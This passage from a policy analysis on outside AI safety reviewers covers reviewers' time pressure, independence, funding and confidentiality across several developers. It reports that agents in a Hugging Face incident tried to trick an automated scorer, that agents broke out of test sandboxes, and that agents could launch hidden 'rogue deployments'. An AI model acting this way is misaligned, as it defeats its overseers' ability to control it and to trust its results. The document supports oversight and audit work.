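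Wijk and colleagues accept most of these limits and describe them at length, but they defend starting early. OpenAI was still investigating when they arrived, so they could question the staff working on the incident and ask for more data as their understanding improved. They also worried that developers would stop inviting outside investigators if the investigations became too unpleasant.

The results partly support this defence. By asking questions and reporting what was missing, the team increased the number of transcripts it had from 80 to 1,300. It also corrected the accepted explanation of the attack. In July, The Decoder had reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The team found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Forlini (2026) reports the same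 explanation from METR and Redwood in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A developer relying on the earlier explanation would guard the answers, which would not have stopped these agents.

But the defence does not cover the questions the agreement left out. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report covers events before and after the attack, but the outside team did not see it before publication or check its claims. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI alone for what happened outside the agreed period and whether its fixes will work.

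The review properly investigated how the agents behaved for about a week, but not why OpenAI's training produced such agents. A client that needed to know why would have had to commission another investigation. Wildeford's comparison with air crashes is fair on that point, though it also suggests a kinder reading. The report appeared 28 days after the agreement, and aviation rules allow 30 days for a preliminary report alone. Wijk and colleagues call their own answers preliminary, so it would be reasonable to judge them by that standard.

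Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used simulations to test whether more data and computing can make up for limited access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. Extra queries and computing helped more than extra access when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting that a developer had reported a false response. To detect lies by language models, the auditor mainly needed to see the internal layer nearest the model's output.

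Two of the three tasks used small models the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not carry over to a large incident. They do suggest that whether more computing helps depends on the question under review. It could have helped the Hugging Face team count messages or put events in order, but not learn what the missing model would do in a new situation, because testing that requires running the model.

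### How time pressure affects other reviewers

No one seems to have measured how deadlines or workload affect AI safety reviews, but researchers have measured these effects among patent examiners, drug regulators and food inspectors.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used more than a million applications to follow individual American patent examiners through promotions. Examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application. Each promotion reduces the time they get for the same kind of application, so an examiner at the top grade has about half as long as one near the bottom.

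After a promotion, examiners cited less earlier work and made fewer of the rejections that take time to justify. The grant rate also rose with promotion, by more than ten percentage points between the lower grades and the top one. The additional patents appeared weaker than average, judging by how the European and Japanese patent offices had treated the same inventions.

One objection is that promoted examiners also have more experience and less supervision. Frakes and Wasserman allowed for experience, and greater skill would not explain why the additional patents were weaker. Lighter supervision is harder to rule out because senior examiners can approve more of their own decisions.

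The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a different objection in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001). Few patents matter commercially, so he thought it cheaper to examine most lightly and leave the important ones to the courts. Frakes and Wasserman later calculated that longer examinations would save more than they cost. Lemley's argument works better for AI incidents if a scoping visit can identify the ones that matter, but it fails if a quick look would miss a dangerous one.

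The result about patent examiners probably transfers well to AI reviewers. Examiners need evidence to reject an application, so the applicant tends to win if time runs out. In the same way, a developer's account tends to stand if reviewers run out of time to find evidence that it is wrong. The size of the effect may differ, since AI reviewers handle few cases and have no production quotas.

Drug approvals offer evidence about how deadlines affect reviews. Since 1992, American law has set target dates for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to finish reviewing new drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched together in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn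 for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a new warning of the most serious kind.

Withdrawals are rare, so these figures are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that after they corrected errors in the data, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and his co-authors reanalysed the data and maintained that the pattern held. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

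Even if the pattern is real, haste may not fully explain it. Drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to review, so more of them would still be undecided as the deadline approached. This makes the drug studies weaker evidence than the patent study, which followed the same examiners as their time changed.

The drug studies are still a useful warning about fixed publication dates. The Hugging Face team published on the same day as OpenAI and did one part of its analysis, using an AI model to sort messages by topic, at the last minute. The team had no chance to check what surrounding text the model had received. Nobody has shown that this caused an error.

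*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, 2020) analysed about 12,000 food inspections by 86 inspectors in three American states. Inspectors reported about 3 to 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. They also reported more violations after inspecting a place that did badly.

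Inspectors did not visit kitchens in random order, and kitchens may be cleaner at some times of day. Ibanez and Toffel controlled for the time of day and for differences between establishments, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The effects are small, and an inspector who visits several kitchens a day is more like someone who checks dozens of AI findings a day than a reviewer who spends weeks on one case. In a shared pool, reviewers may also be stricter with the next client after a severe incident than after a mild one.

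### Checks that protect depth

A pool can set a minimum number of reviewer-days for each question and drop questions when it can't meet the minimum. The Hugging Face team had 18 days on site for seven questions, or about 2.6 each. Three questions were about basic facts, and the other four needed much more interpretation. If the minimum were two reviewer-days for a factual question and four for one about reasoning, cooperation or concealment, the seven questions would need 22 reviewer-days. The team would have had to drop one of the harder questions or get four more days.

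These minimums are guesses, and a pool should replace them with figures from its own records. It should also set a minimum for how much of the activity the evidence covers. Four reviewer-days spent on transcripts that hold 30% of the activity could give a worse answer than two spent on transcripts that hold 90%. When the records are incomplete, the pool can test a random sample, as Wijk and colleagues did, and report how much of the activity the records cover.

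In the earlier example, A has 15 reviewer-days left after its scoping visit. With the same minimums, these would cover three factual questions and two harder ones, and leave one day for a second reader. A's managers would know at the start which questions they must answer themselves.

The report should also list what the reviewers did not examine, and who decided that. The Hugging Face report is a good model for the first part. For each question, the list should separate three cases that can look alike to a reader in a hurry:

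- the reviewers looked and found nothing
- they looked at only part of the evidence
- they did not look

This matters most when time runs out, because of the danger the patent study points to. If reviewers cannot establish whether an agent deceived its operators, they should write "not established" and explain what would settle the question. They should report finding no deception only if they also say how hard they looked.

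Reviewers can state how confident they are in each main conclusion and why. A government learns more from "about 90% confident, because we traced most of the messages ourselves" than from "likely". If a conclusion depends on AI analysis, reviewers should also report how many of the findings people checked and how many of those were wrong. After several reviews, the pool can check whether conclusions held with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time.

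The first written note, due at 72 hours in the procedure above, has to be brief. An interim report could follow within two weeks. It should contain only facts that a person has checked, such as which models took part, when the activity stopped and what evidence is missing, because early conclusions may change. The first draft of the Hugging Face report was finished three days after the investigation began, and much of the team's understanding later changed.

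The pool should set a separate date for the full report and reserve reviewer-days for it when the review starts. Otherwise the pool will send everyone to the next emergency and the interim report will become the final one. If the evidence is still incomplete on that date, the pool can publish what it has established and keep the other questions open. This removes some of the pressure to reach a verdict on a fixed day, a pressure that may have affected the FDA. It also takes more time, because reviewers have to write two reports and answer questions about both.

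Someone who did not take part in the investigation should read the evidence as well as the draft. This reader should choose which findings to check, because the investigators would probably choose from the parts they understood best. The reader should also use a different AI model from the investigators' and start the day with the hardest judgements. In one day, the reader could check about 16 findings, spending half an hour on each. If one finding in ten were wrong, the reader would have about an 81% chance of catching at least one mistake. If only one in 50 were wrong, the chance would be about 28%. A one-day check can therefore reveal careless work, but it can't establish that a report is correct.

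## Keeping reviewers independent of those they serve

All of these checks depend on reviewers reporting what they find. Reviewers may withhold findings if the developer under review pays them or can choose not to invite them back. A reviewer is independent if it can choose its questions, reach its conclusions and publish them without the reviewed party's consent, and without fear of losing money or access. Few reviewers fully meet this standard, and the shortage of reviewers changes how much each weakness in their independence matters.

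### How reviewers lose independence

The most familiar threat to reviewers' independence is that the developer they review pays them. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. Scarcity reduces this danger because a reviewer with a queue of clients can replace one it offends, but it does little for a small review firm with most of its staff working at one developer.

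Reviewers who take no fee still depend on developers for access. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a reviewer such as METR would lose much of what it exists to study if it fell out with one of them. But a developer that has promised outside reviews would also find METR hard to replace, so each has some leverage over the other.

It is harder for readers to notice when a developer has controlled the scope of a review. A report can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave out the model or the month in which things went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes developers as engaging outside assessors at the times and to the depth most likely to produce useful results. That may be sensible for routine tests, but after an incident a developer is badly placed to choose which questions deserve depth. A shortage of reviewers makes this worse, because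 a team with few days to spare may welcome a narrow assignment it can finish.

A developer can also control what a reviewer publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of its tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed in June (METR, 2026). A reviewer in demand can more easily refuse such a condition.

The hope of a future job may also affect reviewers, though the evidence from finance is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, found that credit analysts who left to join companies they had rated had given those companies inflated ratings before they moved, compared with other agencies' ratings. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and three colleagues, found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on the whole, pursued their cases more aggressively,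 perhaps to show their skill. The credit analysts are the closer comparison, since an AI reviewer might well join the company under review. A reviewer with several job offers has less need to please any one company, but companies will keep making offers while reviewers are scarce.

Finally, a reviewer's employer may have other business with the developer. Large consultancies have this problem more often than small nonprofits, and they are also the firms best able to supply staff quickly when specialists are busy.

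A government with an urgent incident may find that the only available reviewer has a conflict of interest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's system has a serious hidden fault. An independent reviewer would report such a fault 90% of the time and a conflicted one 60% of the time, and neither would report a fault that did not exist. A review that finds nothing would then lower the chance of a fault to 4% if the reviewer is independent, but only to 15% if the reviewer is conflicted. The conflicted review is therefore much better than none, and any fault it reports is as reliable a finding as an independent reviewer's. The government should act immediately if the conflicted reviewer reports a fault, and get a second opinion when it can if the reviewer finds nothing.

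### The terms that reviewers got in 2026

METR's terms with Anthropic improved during 2026. Early in the year, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring. METR gave the company a 26-page report, but only some of METR's own staff saw even a redacted version (METR, 2026).

The joint test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer also had strict terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the two researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. They also had not checked OpenAI's claim to have fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using.

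In October, Anthropic gave up much more control. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. METR seems to have used its bargaining power as a scarce reviewer, but Anthropic had also made a public promise in September and might have given up this control anyway.

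The table compares these terms with the other terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* covers the funding at Anthropic, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) covers it at OpenAI. For OpenAI, thezvi also quotes the announcements by the company and its assessors at length, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives the company's general rule on redactions.

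| Developer and reviewer | Length | Access | Who pays | Publication and redaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR (highest tier) | unknown | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | CNA |
| Anthropic, middle tier (no reviewer named) | unknown | More information than the lowest tier | unknown | No approval needed; reviewers can challenge redactions publicly | CNA |
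| Anthropic, SecureBio (lowest tier) | unknown | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | unknown | Anthropic must approve | CNA |
| Anthropic, Faculty | unknown; investment planned over five years | Employee-like access planned in September, but more limited than METR's in October | Anthropic, for now | More limited than METR's | The Tribune, CNA |
| OpenAI, Apollo | 4 months | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | OpenAI | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | thezvi, Infobae |
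| OpenAI, METR | unknown | Samples of models and records from one large training run; scope of a second assessment not agreed | No fee; free computing possible | Findings published after OpenAI redacts confidential material | thezvi, Infobae, Boise State Public Radio |
| OpenAI, Transluce | 6 weeks, with about 8 more intended | Selected models, alignment tests and approved researchers | No fee; free computing possible | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI | thezvi, Infobae |
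| OpenAI, Goodfire | unknown | Internal workings of models and training runs | OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some published | thezvi, Infobae |

METR appears twice in the table, with employee-like access at one developer and samples from a single training run at the other. Readers can therefore learn little from its name on a report about how free it was in that case.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about publishing what staff say in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a log. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't publish what the engineer said.

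According to Infobae, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, which could cover a lot of the evidence about an incident. As a partial safeguard, the board committee that oversees safety can read the full reports and question the evaluators directly. Managers therefore can't use redactions to keep findings from the board, but the public still has to trust the committee.

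### Disputes over money, access and dismissals

On September 18, Anthropic announced that Faculty would evaluate its models. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what evaluators need in order to be independent. The letter's minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

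The letter's conditions do not rule out fees, so Apollo could meet them while taking OpenAI's money if the amount does not depend on the results. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has more difficulty meeting them because of its partnerships with AI developers. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

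A critical report from Faculty could therefore damage products that its parent company helps clients install. Anthropic argues in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. That may be true, but it does not remove the conflict. It would be hard to call Accenture independent of either developer under the letter's conditions. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will work for other AI developers in similar roles, so the same problem may arise there.

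Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that, under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators must not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Anthropic pays Faculty, so either Anthropic does not count fees for work as funding, or Faculty does not meet the test.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR did publish that it had found holes in Anthropic's monitoring. This is only modest evidence of independence, because METR also concluded that none of the holes severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report. A finding that could delay one of Anthropic's products would be a harder test of METR's independence.

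The dispute over OpenAI is mainly about whether it has kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

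Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms. Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. The access may still be enough for some assessors' tasks. Transluce, for example, probably doesn't need Slack to judge the quality of a set of alignment tests. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and Slack messages would be very useful for checking that. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with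 external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason to use outsiders, but assessors are less likely to find a blind spot if they see only what the company has thought to offer.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. All three have since criticised the November agreements. Mikita Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

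The three know OpenAI's practices firsthand, but they also have a grievance. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether these three did. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with reviewers. UA.News reports that Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A developer could go further and promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering a reviewer's questions.

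Disputes over redactions are harder for outsiders to follow, because they can't see what is missing. METR has tried to help by describing what was withheld from readers. In its Frontier Risk Report in the spring, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, gives a weaker assurance. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

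METR's November review of Anthropic's next report came from a study that began in August, two months before Anthropic announced METR's right to question redactions. That right may not have covered the November review, so readers should check what the review discloses about missing material.

### Advising a regulator while depending on the regulated firm

A reviewer in a shared pool may advise a government on whether to restrict a developer while asking that developer for access, a conflict that the developer's own consultant does not have. METR, for example, helps the EU AI Office while its researchers work inside Anthropic, one of the companies that the Office supervises. METR's president also testified to the US Senate about OpenAI's agents, and less than seven weeks later METR had an agreement with OpenAI for more access to its models. There is no sign that he softened his testimony, but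 a senator would have wanted to know if talks were under way.

The conflict can also distort advice that doesn't favor the developer. A reviewing body that helps a regulator choose its methods may prefer the ones the body already uses, which would bring it more work. Developers who come to see a reviewer as the regulator's informant will probably give it less access, so both the reviewer and the regulator will know less.

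State institutes face the same problem when firms grant them access voluntarily. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed that they did. Britain's government could warn the public that the safeguards were unverified, but the institute would still need OpenAI's cooperation to test its next model.

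A legal right of access would remove much of this dependence. When the European Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, the developer has to cooperate whether or not it likes them. But the experts may still want the developer's goodwill for their own research, so the Commission should ask what other access they have or are seeking. It can also bar anyone who works inside a developer from advising on that company. This would exclude the six METR people at Anthropic from advising on Anthropic. Barriers between them and their colleagues could stop them from sharing secrets, but METR as an organisation would still have a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

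If the only adviser available to a regulator has a conflict of interest, the regulator should publish the conflict along with the advice. After the 2009 flu pandemic, critics attacked the World Health Organization over its advisers' undisclosed ties to drug companies.

### What the remedies cost

Reviewers can refuse all fees, as METR does, if donors fund them as generously. If every reviewer had to do this, two of OpenAI's four assessors would have to find donors or stop reviewing. Donors can also have interests, which is the basis of Sacks's complaint. A reviewer that takes no fee may still need free computing from the developer, as the Hugging Face team did.

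With a pooled fund, reviewers could still be paid without taking money directly from the company they review. Anthropic favours pooled or government money in the long run. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord needed one assessment a year of about 500 reviewer-days, or 3,000 in all. At $2,000 a day, roughly METR's highest advertised salary, staff would cost $6 million. If reviewers used as much computing per day as the Hugging Face team did on site, the computing would cost another $66 million. Most assessments would probably need much less, but a fund that covered only salaries would leave reviewers dependent on free credit from developers.

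These sums are small beside the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest over five years. The harder problem is probably developers' control over the money. If a developer can stop contributing after an unfavorable report, the fund has the same weakness as a fee, so contributions should be fixed for several years or required by law. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, pays its examiners from compulsory charges on those banks.

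A third party could also choose the reviewers. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with 473 factories. About half of them had randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accuracy. They were 80% less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

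The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A second inspector can also repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about why an AI agent lied. Still, the result suggests that much of the problem comes from who chooses and pays the auditor, and a pool can change both.

The assigner needs more than one free team to choose from, which a small pool doesn't always have. In the earlier example of four shared teams with an offered load of 2, 71% of incidents arrive when at least two teams are free. Another 19% arrive when only one is free, so the assigner can send that team or nobody.

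Rules that bar reviewers with conflicts further reduce the choice of reviewers. The size of the reduction depends mainly on whether the rules cover one client or the whole industry, as the same four-team example shows.

| Rule | Incidents that nobody reviews |
|---|---|
| No team barred | 9.5% |
| Each team barred from a different one of the four clients | 12% |
| Two teams can serve only clients 1 and 2, and the other two only clients 3 and 4 | 20% |
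| One team barred from every client | 21% |
| Two teams barred from every client | 40% |

Barring each team from only one client adds less than three percentage points to the share of incidents that go unreviewed, because an incident is missed only if all four teams are busy or the only free team is barred from that client. Barring a single team from the whole industry more than doubles that share. Clients that want strict rules should therefore apply them to particular pairs of reviewers and developers where they can. A firm like Accenture, which does business with several developers, would still lose most of its usefulness as a reviewer.

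The same reasoning applies to cooling-off periods, during which someone who has left a developer can't review it. Suppose three of the 12 reviewers in the earlier emergency had worked at developer B within the past two years. If the rule barred them from reviewing any developer or advising any government on an incident, the pool would have 90 reviewer-days instead of 120. If it barred them only from reviewing B, they could work on the other two cases, and the pool would keep all 120 reviewer-days.

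Cooling-off periods can also apply to people who leave the pool. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. This deals more directly with reviewers' hopes of being hired by those they review, and it doesn't shrink the pool at the start. But a young researcher might refuse to join METR if doing so meant a year without work afterwards. The pool could pay departing reviewers during the waiting period, which would be better than failing to recruit them.

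Rotation prevents reviewers from becoming too friendly with the staff they work beside. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, writing in Global Security Mag, notes that large banks get rotating teams of examiners. If each newcomer needed two weeks to learn a developer's systems, replacing all six METR researchers at Anthropic once a year would take 60 reviewer-days, as much as the full review that developer B needed. Replacing two people a year and changing the team's leader more often would take less time. A shared pool can send the departing reviewers to other clients, though a developer may object if they go straight to its rival.

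Of the ways to protect independence, common contract terms rule out the fewest reviewers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR and Transluce, has written AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. A developer can replace one evaluator that refuses a bad contract, but if all the qualified evaluators refuse the same terms, it has to improve them or go without a review. Scarcity makes a joint refusal more powerful because few specialists are outside the group. But a refusal could fail in an emergency, when the developer may prefer no review or may turn to a consultancy that has not adopted the standard.

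*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage et al., 2026), the paper behind AVERI's four levels of assurance, proposes a broader set of rules. Auditors would disclose financial ties and use standard contracts that stop companies from shaping the scope or suppressing findings. The paper also recommends cooling-off periods and a search for alternatives to companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Disclosure and standard contracts would remove almost nobody from the pool, so there is little reason to delay them. Cooling-off periods for the whole industry make more sense once the pool has grown, because they would remove some of the people who know the developers' systems best.

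In an emergency, the only person in a pool with a rare skill may have a conflict of interest. The pool can still use her in a limited role. She can extract the data and explain how the system works, while someone without the conflict chooses the questions, checks a sample of her work and writes the conclusions. The report should name the conflict and show which findings depend on her work.

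## Protecting secrets and reporting to several clients

Reviewers who serve several developers learn things that each developer wants to keep from the others. Many of these secrets, such as a model's release date, can be kept without hurting anyone. But a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement with one developer may find a weakness there that its rivals probably share, and the agreement forbids telling them.

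### Warning rivals about a shared weakness

Suppose a reviewer at one developer finds that agents can escape from a type of sandbox that three other developers also use. If each of the three has a 60% chance of having the same fault, on average nearly two of them have it. The reviewer still can't warn them about it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which evaluators may not publish a developer's confidential information without its consent.

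The break-ins during Irregular's hacking tests suggest that a warning could be useful. When Anthropic disclosed its cases in July, it encouraged other developers to search their own records. If a reviewer had noticed Anthropic's first break-in in April and been free to warn others, Google might have checked its tests before Gemini's break-ins in May, though the two cases may have had different causes.

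The simplest option is to ask A for consent. A has some reason to agree, since it would want the same warning from its rivals, and the reviewer can offer to leave out A's name. But A may fear bad publicity or a lawsuit, and the other developers remain in danger while A's lawyers consider the request.

The reviewer could instead send every developer a general warning that doesn't reveal where the weakness came from. This works badly if everyone knows that the reviewer is at only one company. Rivals would find the source harder to guess if the reviewer had four clients, which is a small advantage of a shared pool. Even so, a reviewer can easily give the source away. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. A pool could hide the source better by regularly sending all developers a list of things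 to check and adding the new weakness to the next one. The warning still has to be specific enough to act on, and each added detail makes A easier to identify.

A third option is to tell a government. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a 2026 series by members of the international network of AI institutes, suggests that evaluators could securely send methods for defeating a model's safeguards to its developer or to the network's members. Institutes have shared results before. In 2024, the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed the results to its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

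That was a planned test, and the two institutes had an agreement to cooperate. A reviewer with a private contract might need A's permission, or a law that overrides the contract. A government might also punish A, or keep the weakness secret so its own spies could use it. If either happened, developers would probably show reviewers less.

The last option is to write a duty to warn into the agreement before any incident. Security researchers already set deadlines for software makers. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and seven days if attackers are already using it. A reviewer pool could move faster because it would be telling a few developers, not the public. The duty might work like this:

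1. It applies when a weakness could cause serious harm and at least one other developer probably shares it.
2. The reviewer tells A first. A then has 72 hours to start a fix and suggest changes to the warning, or 24 hours if agents are already exploiting the weakness.
3. The reviewer sends the other developers enough detail to find the fault in their own systems, without A's name or business secrets. They must keep the warning confidential.
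4. If A objects, an engineer whom all the developers approved in advance decides before the deadline.

Developers might refuse to sign, or show reviewers less after signing. But if four developers are equally likely to have a fault that the others share, each would receive three warnings for every one it caused. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and the deadline partly meets that demand. A duty to warn therefore seems the best of the four options, and a reviewer can still ask for consent to tell rivals sooner.

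### How METR reviewed four developers at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the best working example of one team holding secrets from several rivals. METR assessed whether AI agents inside each of four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It asked separately whether agents had the means to do this, whether they might try, and whether the company's safeguards would give them the opportunity.

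METR saw the unedited reasoning of each company's internal models and learned how the company used and monitored them. It then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which unpublished facts it could disclose, METR wrote one public report. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped negotiate the agreements, puts the public report at more than 300 pages. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

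METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. In its progress report, METR says it could reach this conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed because its analysis was broad and its access deep. Comparing companies also helps to show whether a problem is peculiar to one of them. A report on several companies can use private evidence without revealing which company supplied it, which is hardly possible in a report on one. METR's collection of incidents included some that companies had reported privately, so each developer could learn from its rivals' problems.

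In return, METR accepted limits on what it reported. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR disclosed that they had done so only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some interesting details that supported its main claims, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant.

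These losses matter little for judging whether the industry as a whole posed a significant risk, which was the question METR had set itself in its November 2025 progress report. They matter more to a government that has to decide which company to restrict, since the public report would not help it much. A shared pool could give governments a confidential comparison of developers, if the developers agreed to it at the start.

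Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any time before they approved the use of their information. This probably made recruiting easier, but in an incident the developer with the worst findings would have the most reason to leave. If the pool announces the participants on the first day, the public will at least notice when one drops out.

The assessment period ended on March 16, about nine weeks before publication. Approvals can account for only part of that time, but even a one-week approval process would be too slow in an emergency. Developers could agree beforehand that reviewers may always release the basic facts that belong in an interim report.

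### Barriers between teams that serve rivals

Developers fear that reviewers will take their secrets to competitors. Reuters reports two measures that were under discussion in October: the developer's employees would watch embedded evaluators at work, and evaluators could not work at two developers at the same time. The first might make staff less willing to speak openly to reviewers. The second would do less damage to a review, but each reviewer could serve fewer clients.

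METR already has information barriers, which are rules and technical controls that keep a project's secrets from colleagues who aren't working on it. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also work on a private copy of METR's analysis code. New employees practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews.

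Such barriers are hard to keep in an organisation of about 35 people. Codenames hide little because only a handful of companies build frontier models and everyone knows which colleagues have moved into Anthropic's offices. METR also warns staff that names in calendar entries appear on the displays outside meeting rooms, and that some rooms have poor soundproofing. The managers who assign people and approve reports for one developer probably have to do the same for its rivals, so it is harder to keep information separate among managers than among researchers.

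Each barrier also divides the pool of reviewers. If METR gave each of four developers a separate team of six, the size of its team at Anthropic, it would use 24 of its 25 technical staff. The one person left could not check four reports and also take on a new incident. A specialist with a rare skill could help only one developer, even if the other three also needed her.

Waiting periods between rival clients would leave more incidents unreviewed. If each of the four shared teams in the earlier example had to wait a month before its next client, an incident would occupy a team for four months instead of three, and the unreviewed share would rise from 9.5% to about 17%. That share would be a little lower if a team could return to the same client without waiting.

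Strict barriers would also deprive reviewers of useful evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of Anthropic's February risk report drew on unpublished information that Anthropic had shared with METR in other projects. A barrier around each project would have excluded that information, even though no rival was involved.

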